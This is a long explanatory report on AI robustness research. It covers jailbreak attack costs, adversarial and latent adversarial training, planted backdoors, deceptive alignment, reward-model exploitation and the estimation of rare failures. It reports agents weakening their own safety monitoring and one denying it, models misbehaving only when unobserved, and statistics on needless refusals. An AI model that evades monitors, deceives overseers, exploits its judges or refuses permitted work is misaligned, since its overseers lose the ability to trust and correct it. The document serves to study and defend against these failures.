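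In both cases, the test queries and the later queries came from the same distribution, so the forecast covers more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues describe the attackers in their tests as non-adaptive. An attacker who reads a refusal and rewrites the query draws from a different distribution. An optimized query with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the original distribution would have no noticeable effect on Q(n) for any realistic n, even if it succeeded every time. Jones and colleagues point out that search has the opposite weakness, because it can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice".

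Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 is already a small search, but an ordinary user could have typed any of them.

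Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the rewordings to forecast the worst of the rest, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request appeared in both groups. Forecasting for entirely new requests would be harder. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecasting method, fine-tuning agents so that forecasts from a small set of tasks hold for the worst case in a larger set.

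### Replaying real conversations

A developer with many users can test a new model on real queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

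OpenAI also had a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The researchers tested whether these prompts or replayed ordinary conversations better predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the right direction 92 per cent of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. The comparison covers only a few categories of forbidden content, and the challenging prompts were a fixed set rather than a new search against each model. Still, it suggests that a model can improve on prompts chosen for their difficulty without improving in ordinary use.

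For GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

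The method would usually miss rarer failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a related method for finding prompts that produce severe failures and estimating how probable such failures are under a stated distribution of prompts.

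### The price of an attack

For an attacker, the number of ordinary queries before a failure matters less than the effort needed to find a query that works. Howe and colleagues attacked text classifiers by adding ten tokens to each text, and varied how much computation the attacker could use. Attack success rose smoothly with computation for both ordinary and adversarially trained models. For neither kind did they find a point at which more computation stopped helping.

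Larger models were not reliably harder to fool without training against attacks. In the more recent Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed harder to fool on film reviews but not on spam. Among chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had received safety training, larger models were better at resisting attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example in safety training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) found no statistically significant effect of size across seven open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, though a sample that small could detect only a very strong effect.

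Adversarial training considerably increased the computation an attack needed to succeed. In each round, Howe and colleagues searched for 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. In spam detection, an attack that used a millionth of the computation spent on the model's original training succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10 per cent of the time afterwards. The adversarial training used a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the original training.

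To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much computation A an attacker needs for a success rate of 2 per cent after the developer has spent C on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the results lie close to straight lines, which corresponds to

$$A = kC^{s}$$

where k depends on the model. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size they compared. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling C would raise A by only 41 per cent, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed more often than before. Larger models had a higher k, which reduced the attacker's advantage. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually cost more than defending it, but the largest model that the researchers trained against attacks had only about 12 billion parameters. The formula also compares a cost that the attacker pays for each text with one that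 the developer pays once.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether training against one attack protects models against another. Training on randomly chosen tokens gave limited protection against tokens chosen by a gradient search. It cut that search's success rate from above 95 per cent to below 75 per cent for small models, and helped larger models less. Training on the gradient search did protect models against a weaker kind of search. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the attacker put the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably did so when the tokens were at the beginning.

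### Training stages and model size

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation needed to make chat models answer harmful requests. The attacks were a gradient search, an attacking model that rewrites failed requests, and a set of ready-made templates. The table gives the average computation spent per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, by the time an attack had succeeded on half of 200 requests. A dash means the attack did not reach half within ten steps.

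| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers | – | – | 52 |
| After training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

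Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. It was hardest to attack after the first stage, when it had learned from example answers. The next two stages, which trained it to produce answers that people prefer and to solve tasks with checkable solutions, halved the cost of the template attack. Within ten attempts, templates succeeded on 50 per cent of requests to the first-stage model and 90 per cent of requests to the final one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for correct solutions did little to preserve refusals. The costs were measured only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would appear most robust.

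Among the Qwen2.5 models, the gradient search took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, mostly because the largest is about 15 times as big. The largest model was also somewhat harder to break, with the search's success rate after ten steps falling from 99 to 73 per cent. The success rate of template attacks, which take little compute, fell only from 99 to 94 per cent.

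The extra safety training for Qwen3 was reinforcement learning on attacks in ordinary language. It reduced the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98 to 75 per cent, but the success rate of the gradient search rose from 36 to 67 per cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that gradient searches produce text unlike anything in that training. This could explain why the training didn't protect against the gradient search, but not why the model became easier to break. Ten steps is also a short search (Howe and colleagues used up to 128), so a dash in the table does not mean that a longer search would fail.

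### Varied requests compared with attack training

The most direct way to test transfer is to train copies of one model either on more varied requests or against attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3 8B in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Their attack training uses a search to alter the numbers that represent a harmful request inside the model, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. They generated the varied requests with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to requests that might have led to it.

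The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, in per cent. "Varied requests" are new requests generated by the diffusion model, and "any attack" also includes asking the original question repeatedly. The last column gives the score on XSTest, which tests whether a model complies with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Gradient search | Rewriting | Random changes | Varied requests | Any attack | XSTest |
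|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Attack training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Varied requests | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

Training on varied requests roughly halved the success of the gradient search and the rewriting attack, although the training had included neither. Broader safety training therefore did transfer to adversarial search, but incompletely, since an attacker who could try every method still succeeded on 88 per cent of requests. Attack training transferred poorly to varied requests, lowering their success rate only from 98 to 88 per cent. Combining the two kinds of training protected the model much better than either alone.

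However, the varied requests were not a sample of ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests for each harmful answer and kept the 16 that worked best against the model. A model trained on the 16 that worked worst resisted 39 per cent of new varied requests, compared with 78 per cent for a model trained on the best 16 and adjusted to be equally helpful. A model trained on a single effective request for each answer resisted 46 per cent. Choosing requests on which the model failed therefore mattered more than the number of variations, and a developer who only collected more styles of request might gain much less.

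An older result also shows how narrow attack training can be. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested R2D2, a model trained against gradient attacks. Harmful requests succeeded 23 per cent of the time in their original wording, and 98 per cent of the time with up to 20 simple rewordings of each. The paper cites evidence that safety training often carries over to other languages, so it can generalise across a large change in wording and still fail on a small one.

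Long conversations are another kind of variety that short tests miss. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's safety reports, the model responded appropriately to 99.7 per cent of single messages about self-harm but did so in only 82 per cent of longer conversations. That difference appeared without anyone searching for an attack. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ehghaghi and colleagues tested whether training on longer conversations would also make attacks require more effort.

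### The cost in needless refusals

Attack training can make a model refuse too many ordinary requests. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, it lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that look dangerous, by 20 points. The score on a broad test of knowledge hardly moved, from 63.8 to 63.7 per cent. Training on varied requests alone lowered the XSTest score by 12 points.

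The amount of such training matters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on different mixtures of ordinary conversations and refusals of reworded harmful requests. They measured how often attacks succeeded on new harmful requests and how often the model refused harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in training (%) | Attack success (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
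|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The smallest dose of training prevented two-thirds of the successful attacks and raised the rate of needless refusals by only three percentage points. Stopping the remaining attacks caused many more needless refusals. All these attacks used the same kind of rewording as the training, so reducing their successes to zero does not show that the model resists other attacks.

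Developers' recent safety reports suggest that the trade-off has become much milder for ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 handled 98.76 per cent of harmful requests safely, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. Its rate of needless refusal was 0.08 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for Opus 4, a difference well within the margin of error. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Opus 4.5 handled 99.78 per cent of harmful requests safely, but its rate of needless refusal was 0.23 per cent, up from 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had a high rate of safe answers and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among its recent models.

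Resistance to attacks does not always change with these rates. Anthropic also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted this better than Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's tests of requests for help with hacking, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones.

The two measures moved in opposite directions for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless ones. Its resistance to prompt injection had improved, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Successive Claude models differ in much more than their training against attacks, so these reports don't isolate the effect of that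 training. A controlled comparison would start from one model, vary only its training against attacks, and measure harmful answers and needless refusals in replayed conversations, as well as the resources needed for a new attack.

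## What follows for alignment when triggers may be accidental or searched for

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems so powerful that a single failure could be a catastrophe. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divides the problem into supervising work that people find hard to judge and preventing rare catastrophes, a division he credits to alignment researcher Paul Christiano. How hard it is to prevent a rare catastrophe depends a great deal on whether the input that triggers it could come up only by chance or someone could search for it.

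Suppose users send a chat model a billion queries a day. A trigger that occurs in one query in a billion would appear about once a day. A trigger with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ per query would take about 10²¹ days to appear, roughly 200 million times the age of the universe, but a guided search might still find it in an afternoon.

Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of words from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common ones, and an attacker can measure some score, such as how close the model comes to giving a harmful answer. If each correct word raises the score, the attacker can try all 1,000 words in one position, keep the best and move on to the next. If the score doesn't change until every word is right, as with a password, the attacker can only guess whole sequences.

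| Trigger | Probability per query | Expected accidents per day | Most attempts needed, if each correct word raises the score | Most attempts needed, if only the whole sequence does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 3,000 | 10⁹ |
| Ten words | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²¹ | 10,000 | 10³⁰ |

Lengthening the trigger from three words to ten makes an accident 10²¹ times less likely, but the guided search takes only about three times as long. The expected number of accidents is the probability per query times the number of queries. The attacker's effort depends mainly on whether the attacker can learn from near misses, which is usually possible with access to the model's parameters, because they can be used to compute gradients. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini says there is basically one way to generate attacks on image classifiers, which is gradient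 descent.

With enough use, accidents will happen without an attacker. Angell and colleagues point out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. For example, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then denied it.

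The probability of an accident can also change suddenly. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hardly any query in 2026 would trigger the abnormal behavior, but in 2032 nearly every query might, even if no one had searched for the trigger.

### Who or what does the searching

The most familiar case of someone searching for triggers is a hostile user. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI safety group where Hilton works, warns in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that such users may put more resources into their search than the developer put into adversarial training. A developer can slow them down by keeping the model's parameters secret, limiting the number of queries and banning people who keep trying, but these measures don't make other users less likely to hit a trigger by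 accident.

A search can also happen during training, without an attacker. Developers often train a chat model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The chat model learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training will tend to find them.

Suppose that one answer in a million is bad but gets a higher score than any good answer, and that the reward model judges all the others correctly. If the chat model gives one random answer, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad. If a developer instead generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is bad whenever at least one of the n is. The chance of that is 0.1 per cent for a thousand answers and 63 per cent for a million, just as it is with repeated uses of a system. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases,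 but choosing the highest score selects the answers that the model overrates. Answers that it underrates do no such harm, because the developer doesn't keep them.

A developer could limit the damage by generating fewer answers. Choosing the best of n answers can make a bad one at most n times as likely, so a reward model with an error rate of one in a million is fairly safe for choosing among a hundred. Training is harder to limit this way because its effects build up. If a bad answer turned up and each round of training then doubled the frequency of answers like it, about 20 rounds would raise them from one in a million answers to nearly all answers.

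A planning system can run the same kind of search after training. It generates possible plans, uses a learned judge to estimate how good each would be, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and alignment, raises the concern that a judge that is almost always right on natural inputs can still be unsafe if it guides an enormous search through unnatural ones.

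A model could also fail selectively, when it recognises that nobody would notice. ARC calls a system deceptively aligned if it has harmful aims but pretends to be harmless during training. Nobody has to search for an unusual input to cause such a failure, because the trigger may be common in real use and missing only from the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it concludes that nobody is checking, which happens in one test in a trillion but in one real task in a hundred. A million tests would have only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it. Over a billion real tasks a day, it would misbehave ten million times.

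The rule of three gives no assurance here, since it bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. Adversarial testing has a similar problem if the model recognises the attacks as tests.

### Whether safety has to withstand a search

Alignment researchers disagree about how much alignment depends on adversarial robustness. The research group FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that exploitable systems would undermine many alignment plans. Most of these plans use helper systems to train or check a main system, such as the reward model used to train a chat model. If the main system can exploit the helper's errors, training may reward it for doing so instead of for doing the task well.

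FAR.AI subjectively rated several plans by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper.

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Extending an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
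| Tools for testing and inspecting a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation carries less risk because the main system gains nothing by scoring higher than a human example would, but it reaches only about human performance. Letting an imitator consult copies of itself could improve on that, and the imitator would have a reason to avoid asking questions likely to produce bad answers. But one bad answer could still spread through the copies that rely on it.

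Testing tools put no direct pressure on the main system, but they do so indirectly if developers use the results to decide what to train next. A developer who retrains a model until a lie detector stops flagging it has in effect searched for a model that the detector does not flag. That model could be honest, or it could tell lies that the detector misses.

FAR.AI is less concerned about errors in the main system, arguing that a well-aligned system would not necessarily be dangerous even if outsiders could exploit it, especially if the system could improve itself. As evidence that helpers will be exploitable, it cites image classifiers, language models such as Redwood's story filter, and KataGo, all of which determined attackers could still beat. Carlini says researchers have written hundreds or thousands of papers on defences against adversarial examples. In 2023 FAR.AI put the chance of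 solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20 per cent, only afterwards at 45 per cent, and never at 35 per cent. It would count the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller weaknesses remained.

The evidence from attackers does not transfer directly to reward models. KataGo's adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas people can keep correcting a reward model as the chat model learns to exploit it. FAR.AI accepts that this helps, but warns that the chat model may find errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too. KataGo remained vulnerable after nine rounds of defence, which is a discouraging precedent. But a reward model only has to withstand the search that training runs against it, which may be much weaker than a determined attacker's.

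Critics of FAR.AI's position argue that a system nobody optimises against needs to be reliable only on natural inputs. Most users of a chat model never try to break it, and its known jailbreaks hardly affect them. People also hold stable values even though a clever enough manipulator could mislead any of them, partly because they avoid situations where they expect to be misled. On this view, anyone who imagines a system trying to defeat its own safeguards is already assuming that its developers have built an unsafe system.

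Even if no one searches for triggers, natural reliability can be a demanding standard. At a billion queries a day, averaging no more than one catastrophe a century requires a failure rate below about 3 in 100 trillion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 100 trillion tests without a failure. Under the critics' view, there is no attacker to consider, but the developer still needs a way to measure failures that are too rare to sample.

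The main reply to the critics is that optimisation can arise inside a system that nobody attacks. Suppose a hospital uses a planning system that scores each plan by the predicted number of patients who recover. The prediction relies on medical records, so a plan to record more patients as recovered would score highly. If the system searches enough plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it may choose this plan even though no one at the hospital wants it.

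The critics answer that a capable system doesn't have to plan like this. It could aim at the patients' recovery, use its predictions only as evidence, and reject a plan that raises the score by changing the records. A person who wants to be rich does not usually look for ways to be deceived into feeling rich. Training might produce a system with similar habits, because it would have learned to look for treatments that worked.

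But such a system still needs a part that can tell a sensible plan from a trick, and that part could make mistakes on plans unlike any in training. These mistakes may seldom matter if the system considers only familiar treatments. A system that has to invent new treatments will constantly consider unfamiliar plans, and restricting its search enough to avoid them would also make it less useful.

An internal search can also correct some of a judge's errors. When KataGo searched more, the adversary won less often. The rules of Go settle the outcome, so following the moves further gave KataGo better evidence about who would win. A hospital planner has no such rules. If it predicts each further step with the same flawed model, more search may only lead it to plans that the model overrates more.

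Developers could test which of these happens by letting a planner consider more and more plans, from ten to a million, and comparing the judge's scores with the real results or with a much more careful evaluation. The search would be finding better plans if both kept rising, and errors in the judge if the scores rose while the real results got worse. A good result would hold only up to the amount of search tested, and it would be weak evidence about a model that behaved differently when it recognised the test.

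*Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes a 2018 disagreement between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected learned systems to keep "weird squiggles", odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power developers used in training. Christiano thought that a network with enough capacity and data could probably learn to withstand such perturbations through adversarial training.

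The essay leans towards Christiano's view because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers with ℓ2 budgets of up to 10, then attacked them with budgets of up to 30. Two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The altered pictures changed the answers of both the classifiers and people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. The classifiers therefore seem to share some of their remaining weaknesses with human perception.

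This is encouraging for image classifiers but mixed news for alignment. If people's ratings define the right answer, a network that shares people's weaknesses will have the same weaknesses as the reward model, and a search could exploit both at once. Image classification also has a natural set of permitted changes to the input and, in most cases, a clear answer. A commenter on the essay pointed out that adversarial training needs both, and that nobody knows how to specify either for the plans of a very capable AI system.

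### Training against a trigger that nobody has found

Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model fails, and sometimes nobody can produce one. For example, a model that begins to fail only in 2032 might check the date against news events, and no tester in 2026 can accurately report events that have not happened.

Christiano and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, each wrote in 2019 about ways around this problem. ARC describes the resulting proposal, relaxed adversarial training, as "relaxing" the task of finding a catastrophic input. The adversary might give only a description, such as "the news shows that it is 2032", instead of an input. Developers would then examine the model's internals to estimate what it would do if the description were true, and train it to behave acceptably.

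If A is the set of inputs that fit the description and E is the model's error set, then

$$\Pr[x \in E] \ge \Pr[x \in A]\,\Pr[x \in E \mid x \in A]$$

If a situation arises in one query in a billion and the model fails on half of those queries, its overall failure rate is at least 5 in 10 billion. The risk of accidental failure depends on the product of these two probabilities, so a developer concerned with accidents can reasonably give little weight to a situation that almost never arises. But an attacker may be able to create the situation at will. To defend against a search, a developer therefore has to look only at how often the model fails once the situation arises, and do so for every situation an attacker could create.

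Relaxed adversarial training is a general proposal that depends on inferring from a model's internals how it would behave in a situation that nobody can show it. A wrong inference could leave a real failure in place or lead developers to train against one that does not exist.

### Attacking the model's internal activity

Latent adversarial training is a more concrete method that avoids searching for inputs. A network turns an input x into a series of internal numbers before it produces an answer. Call the early layers f and the remaining layers g. Ordinary adversarial training changes x, while latent adversarial training changes f(x):

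$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The search looks for the small change to the model's internal activations that does the most harm, and training adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. The hope is that activations represent concepts such as "it is 2032" fairly simply, so that a small change can produce the same activations as a trigger that would be very hard to find as text. Some activations that the search tries could never result from a real input, and training against them may use up some of the model's capacity for no benefit.

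Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on planted backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a rule that makes a model give a particular wrong output whenever the input contains a chosen trigger. The researchers first trained models on data that included the backdoors. They then trained the models further on clean data that contained no triggers, and compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on the inputs and with random changes to the models' internal numbers.

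One model was a ResNet-50 image classifier with eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a small patch, and four by something that already appears in certain photographs. The researchers also attacked this classifier with 18 methods not used in training. Another model was a classifier trained to detect injuries in Redwood's story data, with each backdoor planted by repeating one mislabelled example 250 times. For text, the ordinary adversarial training altered the numbers that represent each word, not the words.

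For each method, Casper and colleagues trained many versions and plotted ordinary performance against robustness. They then measured the area under the curve formed by the best versions. The table shows how much more this area improved with latent adversarial training than with ordinary adversarial training.

| Model | Test | Extra improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Unfamiliar attacks | 68 |
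| Images | Backdoors with a patch as trigger | 68 |
| Images | Backdoors with a natural feature as trigger | 1.5 |
| Stories | Attacks written by people | 1.1 |
| Stories | Backdoors | 1.0 |

Latent adversarial training produced large gains only in tests with artificial changes to images. It had almost no advantage over ordinary adversarial training against backdoors triggered by natural features, which could appear in a photo by accident. At least for images, the results are therefore better evidence about resistance to new searches than about resistance to naturally rare triggers.

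Results for a text generator were less consistent. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted eight keywords that each set off a string of nonsense. They then trained it further on desirable examples alone. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset, but did worse with another, even though the backdoors were the same.

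With all three methods, including random changes, further training strengthened the backdoors in some runs instead of removing them. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier seen adversarial training entrench a backdoor in a language model. A developer who did not know the trigger would see the model improve on known attacks and have no sign that the hidden failure had become harder to remove. Ordinary adversarial training also made most versions of the image classifier less resistant to the unfamiliar attacks.

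Casper and colleagues found that latent adversarial training was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more effort to set up. It works well only in certain layers, and they chose the layer by testing several for high performance and robustness. A developer could not measure whether a choice of layer had helped remove an unknown backdoor. Planted backdoors may also be easier to remove than the failures that most concern alignment researchers. A model can forget an arbitrary link between a keyword and some nonsense without becoming worse at anything else, but a model that recognises unmonitored situations may use the same knowledge in much of its ordinary work.

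The 2024 experiments did not include jailbreaks. In a later experiment by Hu and colleagues, similar training protected a chat model well against a gradient search but not against varied requests. Attacking a model's internal activations during training removes the need to find a trigger, but the model may still learn to resist only failures that resemble the changes those attacks made.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

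A developer could also estimate the probability of a failure without seeing it happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) tried this on language models small enough for them to check the estimates. They fixed a distribution of input texts and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. The token stood in for a catastrophic output.

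"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true probabilities, it ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions. This gives only a rough answer for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear about four times.

Some of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely. Another method used only the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. It split each record of activity into a part that pushed towards the target token and a remainder, then combined every part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and some may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

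The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. In an example from ARC, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, but if they always occur together, it is one in a hundred. A developer who wrongly assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the probability by a factor of 10³⁸.

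Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave the best estimates and both approaches did better than plain random sampling. However, they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment on the same kinds of models, which had one, two or four layers. For the rarest tokens, the methods that searched for inputs often found none that worked and so estimated zero. The method that recombined internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

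Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in steps. It starts with a population of internal states and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. It discards the states with the lowest scores, copies the others and changes the copies slightly, while keeping them similar to the activity that ordinary inputs produce. It then raises the required score and repeats the process until the token comes first. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the rising thresholds for the score s, the estimate is

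$$\Pr[s \ge L_K] = \Pr[s \ge L_1] \times \Pr[s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1] \times \cdots \times \Pr[s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}]$$

If one in ten states passes each threshold, the probability of passing nine thresholds in a row is 10⁻⁹. Each step needs only enough states to measure a proportion of one in ten, so the calculation doesn't need billions of samples.

The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from the older method, which recombines activity, but they varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the new method's assumptions about ordinary internal activity were wrong for rare cases. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the older method, even though it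 would raise more false alarms.

All these tests were limited to single tokens in very small models. A dangerous plan can take many forms, so a developer would also need a reliable way to recognise one. ARC calls this a catastrophe detector and says nobody yet knows how to build one. ARC's methods based on internal activity also did not outperform importance sampling in its own experiments.

If such estimates became reliable for large models and the assumed distribution matched real use, they would give direct evidence about accidents. For the model that waits for 2032, an estimate based on 2026 queries would be very low and would stop being valid in 2032.

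The same estimate would be of almost no use for predicting an attacker's success, because an attacker does not draw inputs from ordinary use. ARC suggests treating a team of attackers as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities, and estimating the chance that this process produces a trigger. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the team would almost certainly find nothing in a million attempts, but an attacker using the same process for a billion attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of success. A good estimate could reveal that risk in advance, although an attacker with a better method would have better odds.

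Estimates could also help expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is checking. ARC argues that such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave. The chance of this might be far too small for testers to see it happen, but still much larger than the chance of a harmless model stumbling into a complicated catastrophe, so testers could tell the two models apart with an imprecise estimate. Wu and Hilton also propose training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output, which would extend adversarial training to failures nobody has an example of.

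Some triggers would be very unlikely to appear by chance or be found by search. Wu and Hilton discuss SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 seemingly random bits. If a model misbehaved only when those bits matched one particular pattern, a developer who understood the mechanism could estimate the probability at 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without finding a matching text. Near misses would give an attacker no information, so no known search would find a match. But a person who planted the backdoor could have chosen a text first and built its pattern into the model, and could then trigger the misbehavior by typing that text.
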